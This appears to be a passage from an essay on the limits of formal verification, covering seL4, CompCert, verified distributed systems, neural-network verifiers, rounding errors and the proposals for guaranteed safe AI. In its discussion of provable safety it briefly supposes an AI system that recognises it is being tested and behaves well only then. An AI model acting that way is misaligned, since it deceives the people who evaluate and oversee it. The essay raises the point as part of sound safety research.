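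Meier and colleagues conclude that seL4's hardware assumptions do not match reality. This is a little too strong for any given chip, because its firmware may behave perfectly. But a user of the proof has to trust several programs that nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect, and any of them might be able to overwrite the verified kernel.

Their remedy is to write formal descriptions of which parts of a chip can reach which memory addresses, working from the manufacturer's documentation and assuming the worst. A solver could then use such a description to determine whether one piece of software on the chip can access another's memory and so needs to be trusted. The tool was still under development in October 2024. It would replace one broad assumption with many specific ones that an engineer could check. The descriptions could still be wrong wherever the documentation is wrong.

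### Bugs in and around verified software

The software record is easier to interpret because people can look at the faulty lines. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published tests of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled the same program with different compilers and ran the results, and if the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that Yang's group found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

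CompCert's bugs were in its unverified parts, as Paulson mentions. Some were in the front end, which prepares a programmer's text for the verified stages. Others came from the processor model. CompCert sometimes produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because the model didn't limit the number's size. The assembler, a separate program, rejected these instructions, so the mistake did not lead to wrong results. Yang's group found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had some, despite testing CompCert for about six years of processor time.

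Fonseca and colleagues did a similar study of distributed systems, in which several computers keep shared data consistent even if some crash or messages go missing. For more than eight months they examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and documentation, writing test cases, and introducing faults into the network and the file system. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the unverified "shim" that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

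Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment in which the system ran. Verdi's developers had assumed that a single read from a network connection returns a client's whole request, so a request that arrived in two pieces could crash the server. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one, and a user might then see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

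A script in IronFleet reported programs as verified when the prover crashed. It stopped reading the verifier's output at an earlier line that listed no errors, so even a program that asserted a falsehood would pass. The fault was discovered because IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash every time.

One of the specification bugs was an omission from IronFleet's specification. The code ensures that a repeated request takes effect only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug.

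Paulson concludes from CompCert and seL4 that people do not find bugs in verified code. One of Verdi's crashes is a partial exception. A function generated from verified code lists the entries that a server missed while offline. The function calls itself once for each entry, and each unfinished call uses a little stack memory. When one server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was trying to help the one that had fallen behind. The theorem was true of a function with unlimited memory, but the real machine's memory was limited, as were the 8-bit registers in the search for A² = 2B².

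Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols themselves, the complicated rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these 12. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users.

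In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the study should have compared verified systems with systems checked by other techniques, to find which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. He is right that the study doesn't show whether proofs are worth paying for, but it is still evidence about what the proofs achieved. Eight months of searching found no bugs in a place where mature systems have them, which makes it more likely that the running code follows the verified protocols. Three systems are too few, though, to establish a precise rate. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, later examined verified systems in actual use. Their question, whether verification is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical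 projects, is closer to Jones's.

Some proofs describe a system that nobody runs. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections, to make it easier to analyse, and proved the altered version secure. Murray and van Oorschot point out that no implementation of the altered version existed, and that the proof does not settle whether the original was secure.

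### Does a proof show where to look?

Gerwin Klein, who led seL4's verification, argued in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that attackers and reviewers have to concentrate on what remains. The software studies support him, since nearly all the bugs in CompCert and the three distributed systems were in unverified code, in specifications or at the boundary with the processor and operating system. Fonseca and colleagues applied this idea by building tools that test only the parts around the verified code. Most of these parts are short, often a few hundred lines, and the tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

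seL4's own testing follows the same pattern. Besides testing what the proof leaves out, the team runs the kernel together with the libraries and frameworks that people use on top of it, which is where a misunderstanding like Chapar's would appear. Paulson suggests that makers of other products might also test for overheating and for attacks that lower the supply voltage. Neither would show up in a proof about C code.

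The hardware cases are harder for Klein's argument. Before 2014, nobody listing the assumptions of an operating-system proof would have thought to include that reading one row of memory does not change the next row. seL4's current list does cover Rowhammer, Spectre and the ARMv6 marker, but only because its items about hardware and information channels are so general. Engineers can test the kernel's assembly code, but they have no comparable way to test that a processor has no undiscovered features.

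She should therefore treat the two kinds of hardware failure differently when she estimates P(S). Silent corruption affects about one chip in a thousand, a rate found by counting chips. Counting can't give a similar rate for the next Spectre, because chips of the same design share the same features and a million of them provide little more evidence than one. For that kind of flaw, her estimate should depend on how hard clever people have looked. She can be fairly confident that a verified adder will produce correct sums, but much less confident that a verified system will keep a secret from an attacker who can measure timing.

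Murray and van Oorschot ask what a proof is worth once one of its assumptions has failed. They doubt that it loses all its value, but know of no way to measure what is left. In some cases it is clearly substantial. An attacker who can use Rowhammer may be able to get past the memory protection of either a verified or an unverified kernel, but the unverified kernel might also have an ordinary programming error that lets the attacker in without Rowhammer.

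In other cases, it is hard to tell how much of a proof's guarantee remains when a machine departs from the model. The theorem about information flow in seL4 assumes that users have switched off the mechanism by which devices alert programs to new data, because these alerts could carry information. Many systems need the alerts, and the kernel probably still keeps programs' memory separate when they are on. But the theorem does not establish this, because its single conclusion depends on all its assumptions. When Murray and van Oorschot wrote, nobody had proved a version for systems with the alerts switched on.

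## Proofs about the arithmetic of trained neural networks

People designed every circuit and program discussed so far. The behaviour of a learned model, usually a neural network, comes from its parameters, numbers that a training program adjusted to fit data. But once training ends and the parameters are fixed, running the network on a particular chip is a long series of multiplications, additions and comparisons. The chip has finitely many states, so the network is a finite computing system, and the argument for verified circuits applies to it. A theorem about the network's arithmetic, together with the correspondence assumption, predicts which numbers the chip will output.

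Trained neural networks perform so much arithmetic that it is hard to prove anything useful about it. It is also hard to make sure that the theorem is about the arithmetic the chip performs.

### A network with two nodes

Each node in a typical network multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take the tiny network

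f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

and suppose that someone wants to prove that f(x) is negative for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. In the usual 64-bit format there are about 2.7 × 10^15 values of x in that range, and with two or more such inputs there are far too many combinations to test, as with the 64-bit adder.

Interval arithmetic takes only a few lines because it computes bounds for the whole input range at once. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(2x − 1) is between 0 and 0.2. ReLU(x) is between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference is at least 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and at most 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so f(x) is negative throughout this range.

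The true range is narrower. For x up to 0.5, the first term is 0, so f(x) = −x. Above 0.5, f(x) = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1. Both formulas give values between −0.5 and −0.4. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the two nodes as independent. The output could reach −0.6 only if x were 0.6 in one node and at most 0.5 in the other. The wider range proves that f(x) is negative, but it does not prove the stronger, also true, claim that f(x) is below −0.3.

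The excess grows with depth. Suppose each layer of a network turns two numbers u and v into u + v and u − v, with added constants that keep both results positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. Apart from the constants, two layers turn u and v into 2u and 2v, so the true ranges double every two layers. The ranges computed by interval arithmetic double every layer, so after 20 layers they are 2^10, or 1,024, times too wide, and will rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

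Better methods carry formulas such as 2u through the network instead of plain ranges. This works well when each ReLU's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative. If it could be either, the method has to approximate or consider both cases, as with x below and above 0.5. A network with n such ReLUs can have 2^n combinations of cases.

### Collision warnings for drones

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues described a method that was an early success with a useful network. Previous methods designed for networks had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues applied theirs to prototype networks with 300 ReLUs each, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

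ACAS Xu's developers originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left most combinations of inputs untested.

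Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a given rule. It starts with values for all the nodes that satisfy the network's linear equations but may violate some of the ReLUs, and it repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after several repairs have failed. If it rules out every case, the rule holds for every input. There are 2^300 combinations of cases for 300 ReLUs, but the longest of the reported proofs, which covered 41 networks, took about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing.

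Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain head-on situations. Under another rule, a network that has just advised a weak left turn should either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is at a very different height. Reluplex found an input for which one network did neither, and the developers planned to retrain it. A third rule, about distant and slow aircraft, failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. They dropped the rule rather than correct the networks, whereas Turner's test for a specification is that engineers correct the system.

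No kernel checked these proofs. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that the tool therefore did not guarantee correct results, and they hoped that later versions would produce proofs that a separate program could check.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The proof builds networks that evaluate logical formulas. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then

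1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such clauses, and someone who can determine whether its output ever reaches a certain value can determine whether all the clauses can be true together. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Reluplex succeeded because the ACAS Xu networks are much easier than the worst case.

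### The networks that people verify now

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test for verifiers, the programs that try to prove or refute such rules. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems that seven tools attempted. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, but in the competition each had a limit of 116 seconds. These networks have about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million.

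Network size alone doesn't show what verifiers can do. A tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing, so a large network can be included in the competition without anyone having proved much about it. Many of the problems also concern a single image. The tool has to determine whether the network gives the same label to every image that differs from the original by at most a small amount at each pixel, a property called local robustness. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to just one pixel. A local robustness theorem doesn't cover images outside that range, and it doesn't show that the label is right.

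Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, are harder to verify because they multiply calculated values together and contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The competition's problems on image-classifying transformers used two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small, with two or three layers, and the networks label only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many.

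One set of problems concerns language, including whether a chatbot detects when someone is asking if it is a robot. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network, with about 4,000 parameters, sorts these lists into two classes. The verifiers examine only the second network, so no theorem covers the large language model. Each theorem covers a box of lists drawn around various rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box.

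Researchers are still extending the older methods too. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image.

The organisers assume that verifiers may be wrong. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Some problems come from logical formulas whose answers the organisers already know. In another set, every rule is false, so a tool that claims to have proved one probably has a bug. These precautions are sensible, but a verdict from such a tool is still weaker evidence than a proof that a kernel has accepted.

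### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The proof about the 64-bit adder needed only eight cases because the adder's designers had built it from identical cells. Nobody arranges a network's weights to make proofs short, but researchers can look for a pattern in the weights after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this to try to work out what procedure a network has learned.

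Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an explanation can shorten a proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They chose four numbers because trying every input was not feasible for longer lists. With four, there are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and shows that the networks are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

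The weights implement a simple procedure. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, roughly 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copies the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers has little effect. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this type is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers. Checking the simpler lists takes about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer than trying every possible list, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

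Relying more on the explanation shortened the proofs further but weakened their guarantees. With about 2^21 operations, the best proofs guaranteed only about 70 per cent accuracy. The networks were as accurate as before, so the missing 30 points reflect what the shorter proofs could not establish.

Those points disappear because the explanation is only approximately true. The weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst way these could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Chip designers can explain why small voltage errors do not build up, because they designed the gates to restore the signal, but Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for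 why the noise does not build up.

This is good evidence that understanding a network can shorten proofs about it, but the networks had only one layer and were trained on a toy task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The paper presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

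### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with real numbers, but chips round. The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Near 10^16 it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10^16 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it down to 10^16. As a result,

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1.

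Adding real numbers in a different order gives the same sum, but on the chip it can give a different one, even though every transistor works and both sums are what the arithmetic standard requires. As in the 8-bit search that printed A = 16, B = 16, the theorem is about a different arithmetic from the one the chip performs.

Rounding does not invalidate the proof about f(x), because the bound of −0.2 is far from 0 and the errors are around 10^-16. Rounding can matter when a network's margin is as small as its rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. They darkened each image until a verifier would only just certify it as robust, then looked for a slightly altered version that the network labelled differently. They did this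 for five ways of running the same networks with PyTorch, a software library. In 82 of 320 cases they found such an image, although the verifier had certified that none existed. A fast calculation method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Such images are rare enough that a user would be unlikely to meet one by accident, but attackers can search for them, and people want robustness proofs largely because of attackers. A verifier with looser bounds did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images, and the margin in its bounds kept it from certifying any of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin is not a complete solution, since someone who supplies a network can design it to magnify tiny errors.

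Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well or badly depending on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition. The same network could label 98 per cent of digits correctly in one setting and almost none in another. In one case, processing ten images at a time instead of one was enough to cause such a change. They tested ten verifier configurations on four such networks, and every configuration failed on at least two.

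Some of these verifiers allow for rounding to ensure that their bounds contain the exact real-number result. Szász and colleagues proved that bounds calculated with the operations in one order need not contain the result that a chip gets with them in another. The experiments show that someone who downloads a network from a stranger cannot rely on a proof about real numbers. Because nobody would accidentally train a network like the ones tested, the experiments are not evidence that verified networks commonly fail this way.

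### Different answers at temperature zero

Users of language models can encounter the same effect without any attacker. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), chooses one, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software should always choose the most likely token. The same question should therefore always get the same answer in theory, but the answer sometimes changes.

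A language model's answer to a question can depend on how many other people are using the server. The server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch changes as people come and go. The routines that do the arithmetic can give identical results every time for inputs of the same size, but *LLM-42* (2026) describes how they divide up their sums differently for different sizes, which changes the order of addition. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave this explanation in 2025. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) presents it as better than the common explanation, which it calls incomplete, that graphics processors do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

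The changes are tiny, but many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16. If the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores, a different order of addition can reverse their ranking. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later one, so the rest of the answer may be completely different. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities on several kinds of processor. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where a close competitor is more likely.

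The effect can be large enough to distort a test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 12.58 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model ran in BF16 with a batch size of 32. At the same setting, the accuracy of another model of similar size did not vary. Reasoning models write long answers, which probably gives small differences more chances to change a token.

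Server operators can prevent this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making outputs deterministic, acknowledges that special routines can produce answers identical to the last bit, whatever else is in the batch. An operator has to want repeatable answers enough to accept the routines' drawbacks.

### What a better model of the chip can fix

A better formal model can solve the problem of rounding. If a chip always adds in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and use the chip's precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues agree that the verifier's bounds would then hold for the deployed network. Avigad and colleagues similarly used the Cairo processor's own arithmetic in their model of it. Jia and Rinard add that a verifier's developers should state which ways of running a network their results cover. Users could then check an assumption that would otherwise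 be hidden.

A theorem can also cover every order of addition. According to a standard result in numerical analysis, adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For a thousand numbers between −1 and 1, this bound is at most about 0.06 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10^-10 in 64-bit arithmetic. A verifier that widened its ranges by this bound at every sum should remain correct in any order, though it would fail to certify some harmless networks. Finding the exact worst order is much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that it is NP-hard.

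Engineers can also change the network to make proofs easier. Jia and Rinard describe networks whose values are all multiples of a fixed step. If the chip's error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it completely, much as a logic gate restores a voltage. Proofs about such networks can be exact, but researchers have done less work on training and verifying them than on ordinary networks.

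These remedies assume that the chip has no defect that corrupts its arithmetic.

Even a perfect description of the chip would not make a large network easy to verify. It would not reduce the number of ReLU cases or explain why noise in the weights fails to build up, and the verifier would also have to track rounding errors. Changing the network helps here too. Jia and Rinard trained theirs with a method intended to make verification easier, and the verifier could certify 94.63 per cent of the digit images but only 44.73 per cent of the photographs.

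Proofs about language models are much further out of reach. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens, and nobody has written a specification for most of what people want from its answers. A short proof covers every input to the 64-bit adder because the adder's designers built in the regularity that allows it. Nobody has found comparable regularity in a large language model, and that, rather than the number of inputs, is the real obstacle.

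## Proofs about what a learned model will do in the world

The theorems Katz and colleagues proved about the ACAS Xu networks relate five input numbers to five scores, and do not describe how aircraft move. The proofs were intended to help prevent collisions, but whether two real aircraft miss each other also depends on whether the sensors measured the distance correctly, whether the drone turned as advised, and what the other aircraft did.

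A proof can cover some of this. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, the wider family of collision-avoidance systems. They verified part of the problem and used simulated aircraft to investigate issues that the proof had exposed. A theorem that covers more of the world needs more assumptions about it, and their model assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults.

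This difficulty hardly arises for an adder, because people want only its output. But they want a collision-avoidance system, or a chatbot that answers medical questions, for what happens after the output.

### What the adder had

The proof about the 64-bit adder had a specification, since arithmetic defines the correct sum for every pair of inputs. A network that detects pedestrians in photographs has no such specification, because nobody has defined "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Its developers labelled photographs, and a training program adjusted the weights until the network reproduced most of the labels. Those labels don't determine the right answer for a new photograph. Verifiers often prove local robustness instead, which means that small changes to a given photograph don't change the network's output. A network can meet that condition and still miss the pedestrian in the original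 photograph and in every slightly altered version.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces fundamental as well as practical limits. Young shows that even simplified forms of verifying a system's meaning from within are NP-complete. But NP-complete problems can still be manageable in the cases people care about, as with the ACAS Xu networks. An engineer also doesn't need a complete specification of good behaviour to prove something useful, such as that a valve never opens above a certain pressure. The limits matter most when people want to prove a property as broad as "causes no harm".

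The adder also had an accurate formal model. A theorem about a learned model's effects needs a world model, which is a formal model of the system's surroundings. For a self-driving car, the world model would have to include other drivers, wet roads and children who run after footballs.

Finally, engineers built the adder to match its model, and they can replace a gate that drifts out of its voltage range. The designer of a self-driving car can't make pedestrians match a model. When they behave unexpectedly, she can only change the model, just as Paulson's astronomer can only change the theory, and pedestrians behave far less regularly than planets.

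### Two proposals for guaranteed safety

Some researchers nevertheless think that proofs about advanced AI systems are achievable and necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe a way to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability at any intellectual task, that provably meets requirements people set. They expect AI to make this feasible by writing proofs and by helping researchers extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. Special hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof of its safety.

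The best argument for such proofs is that they cover every input, including those that a tester misses but a hostile person or a more capable AI system might find. They also don't depend on how a system behaves in a test, which matters because an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. The person who relies on a proof doesn't have to trust whoever produced it. For example, an untrusted AI system could design a circuit and prove it correct, and a small checker could then accept or reject the proof.

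Tegmark and Omohundro write, "No matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." An AI can't do what is impossible in the world, but a proof only shows that something is impossible in a model, and intelligence helps an attacker find where the model is wrong. Rowhammer exploits one such error in the usual models of memory.

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme has three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The verifier would have to show that, for any sequence a customer requests, the risk of a harmful application is below a conservative limit.

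Dalrymple also wrote the thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that pursues the same idea. The goal in both documents is an upper bound on the probability of harm, so the fact that nobody can prove a probability of zero does not refute them. The scheme also allows weaker verification than a formal proof, such as a procedure whose calculated bound converges to the correct value at a known rate.

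A short calculation shows how much work the world model has to do. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the world model is at most ε. Let δ be the most by which the model's probability for any event differs from the true one. The true probability of harm is then at most

ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million but δ is one in a hundred, the engineer can claim only that the risk is no more than about one per cent. A better proof that lowered ε to one in a billion would make almost no difference. (The situation resembles that of the engineer who distrusts her chip factory, for whom a proof about the design adds little.)

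Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this problem by allowing for Knightian uncertainty, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. The verifier can then work with a set of models and prove that the risk is below the limit in all of them. The engineer only has to assume that some model in the set is accurate, rather than a particular one. This is the strongest version of the proposal, but a set large enough to include an accurate model of something as complicated as a human body will probably also include models in which almost any action might do harm, and the verifier will then approve almost nothing.

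### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. He first describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck to check a navigation design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The tool explored every state of the design and could show that the design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

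Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to programming. If proofs had prevented every programming failure and nothing else had changed, about 40 per cent of missions would still have failed. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but far from a guarantee of success. He also notes that the makers of self-driving cars have enormous incentives to prove them safe and have invested heavily in trying, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

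His next objection is that the dangers people most fear involve living things, which nobody can model accurately enough. He thinks that predicting a new virus's effects by calculation would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect simulator would need the body's starting state. Researchers at Google and their colleagues have mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

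Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says that proving DNA sequences harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reader replied that Dickson had made the proposal sound harder than it was. A synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens would be useful, and the proof would not require simulating anybody. The reply is correct about that machine, but it doesn't answer the objection to the DNA example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The specification there is about harm, not a list of known pathogens, and a pathogen missing from the list could still harm people.

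For misinformation, developers lack even a specification. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so whether a chatbot's answer misinforms depends on where someone later posts it and who reads it there. The chatbot's developers cannot know this when they write the world model.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof about a DNA synthesiser applies to the machine in front of them. The wiring might differ from the design, or somebody might have added a hidden way in. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the computer it runs on. Both cases rest on the correspondence assumption, which the chatbot user can accept only by trusting the operator, although one attraction of a proof was supposed to be that it made such trust unnecessary.

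### Does physics supply the missing model?

Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson in the comments under the post. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything that happens at energies below about 10^11 electron volts. Breaking a chemical bond takes fewer than ten. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that any deeper physics affects everyday life only through this theory. Engineers' models of bridges and bearings are based on this theory and on many experiments, and people are now translating some of these models into Lean.

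One commenter disagreed and offered to bet against it. He argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model implies for almost any everyday event, so nobody would notice if such an event conflicted with the model.

Another commenter, who had worked on simulations of molecules, defended Omohundro on a narrow point. He thought a computer with unlimited speed and memory could calculate the correct freezing point of water by simulating the liquid from the Standard Model alone, without approximations or numbers adjusted to fit experiments. Gravity and the weak nuclear force have no noticeable effect on water, and the strong force matters only because it holds nuclei together, so the relevant theory is that of electrons, nuclei and light. Two different ways of measuring that theory's central constant agree to one part in a hundred million. An unknown effect large enough to change the freezing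 point of water would almost certainly have shown up in measurements on single atoms.

His opponent argued that people without the magical computer have to approximate. Even the defender thought that direct calculations from the theory of quarks could handle a nucleus of only about two particles, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. On the opponent's account, physicists choose each approximation partly by looking at how real materials behave. An educated person who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea that water under great pressure forms the unusual crystal Ice VII.

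The defender replied that good physicists do not just adjust their methods until the answer comes out right. For decades, the standard way of calculating a semiconductor's band gap, which determines how it conducts electricity, gave values that physicists knew were too small. If they had been quietly fitting their calculations to the measurements, the error would have disappeared.

I think the defender is probably right about the magical computer, but that this helps verification very little. He himself said he probably agreed with his opponent about verification. A correct law yields a theorem about water only if somebody can derive it. When physicists replace the law with an approximation, a proof needs a limit on the resulting error. The approximation's success with similar materials is evidence for such a limit, but doesn't prove it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also concedes, in a footnote,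 that perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on what is in human cells, which people have to learn by observation.

Omohundro had a better reply to the complaint about simulation, which was that a proof often doesn't need one. He gave the example of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v. The spring's force is −kx, so the mass accelerates at −kx/m. Its total energy is

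E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The first term changes at the rate mv × (−kx/m), or −kxv, and the second at the rate kxv. These rates cancel, so E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² is never more than E, and the mass never moves further than √(2E/k) from the middle. We can prove this limit for all future times without calculating the mass's position at any of them.

A real spring has friction and may eventually snap, but the method is sound. Essentially the same method replaced 2^128 tests of the adder with eight cases. It works when somebody can find a quantity that stays fixed or within limits. Another commenter doubted that anyone would find such a quantity for a large neural network. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, but said that people could instead constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

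### Physics in a proof assistant

Physicists who use Lean separate deriving a model's consequences from deciding whether the model fits. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, distinguish three questions about a formal result: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physics, and whether its assumptions are appropriate for the system under study. Lean can check only the first of these.

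One example describes a particle by a mass m, a velocity v and a proof that m is positive. It defines the particle's kinetic energy as ½mv², and Lean accepts a short proof that this energy is never negative.

A theorem that kinetic energy is never negative will catch some wrong definitions but not others. If somebody leaves out the square and writes ½mv, the proof fails, because a particle moving to the left has a negative velocity and so a negative energy. If they leave out the ½ instead and write mv², the proof still succeeds. A second theorem, that the energy grows at a rate equal to the force times the velocity, would catch that mistake, because mv² grows at twice that rate. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend building trust in a definition this way, by proving many results that would fail if it were wrong.

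No number of theorems about the definition of kinetic energy as ½mv² would show that the formula is wrong for a fast particle. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, it gives less than half of the true kinetic energy, yet every theorem about the definition is still valid. Physicists learned from experiments that the formula is inaccurate at high speeds, and they have to record the range of speeds for which they trust it.

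For the same reason, Krippendorf and colleagues advise physicists to state a physical assumption as a condition of each theorem that uses it. Physicists could also add the assumption to Lean as a new axiom, but conflicting axioms would make every statement provable. With explicit conditions, anyone applying a theorem to a bridge can see what to check about the bridge.

Formalizing physics already uncovers mistakes, such as a stability condition in a widely cited 2006 paper on the Higgs field that missed some borderline cases. This was an error in reasoning, the kind of error proof assistants are designed to catch.

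In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and he thought this would make safety applications possible. The forecast about proofs has held up well. Krippendorf and colleagues report that general-purpose language models are now very good at proving formal statements, and that in September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which built partly on work by mathematicians. They find AI systems weaker at choosing definitions, because a compiler can reject a bad proof but can't detect that a definition fails to capture the intended concept.

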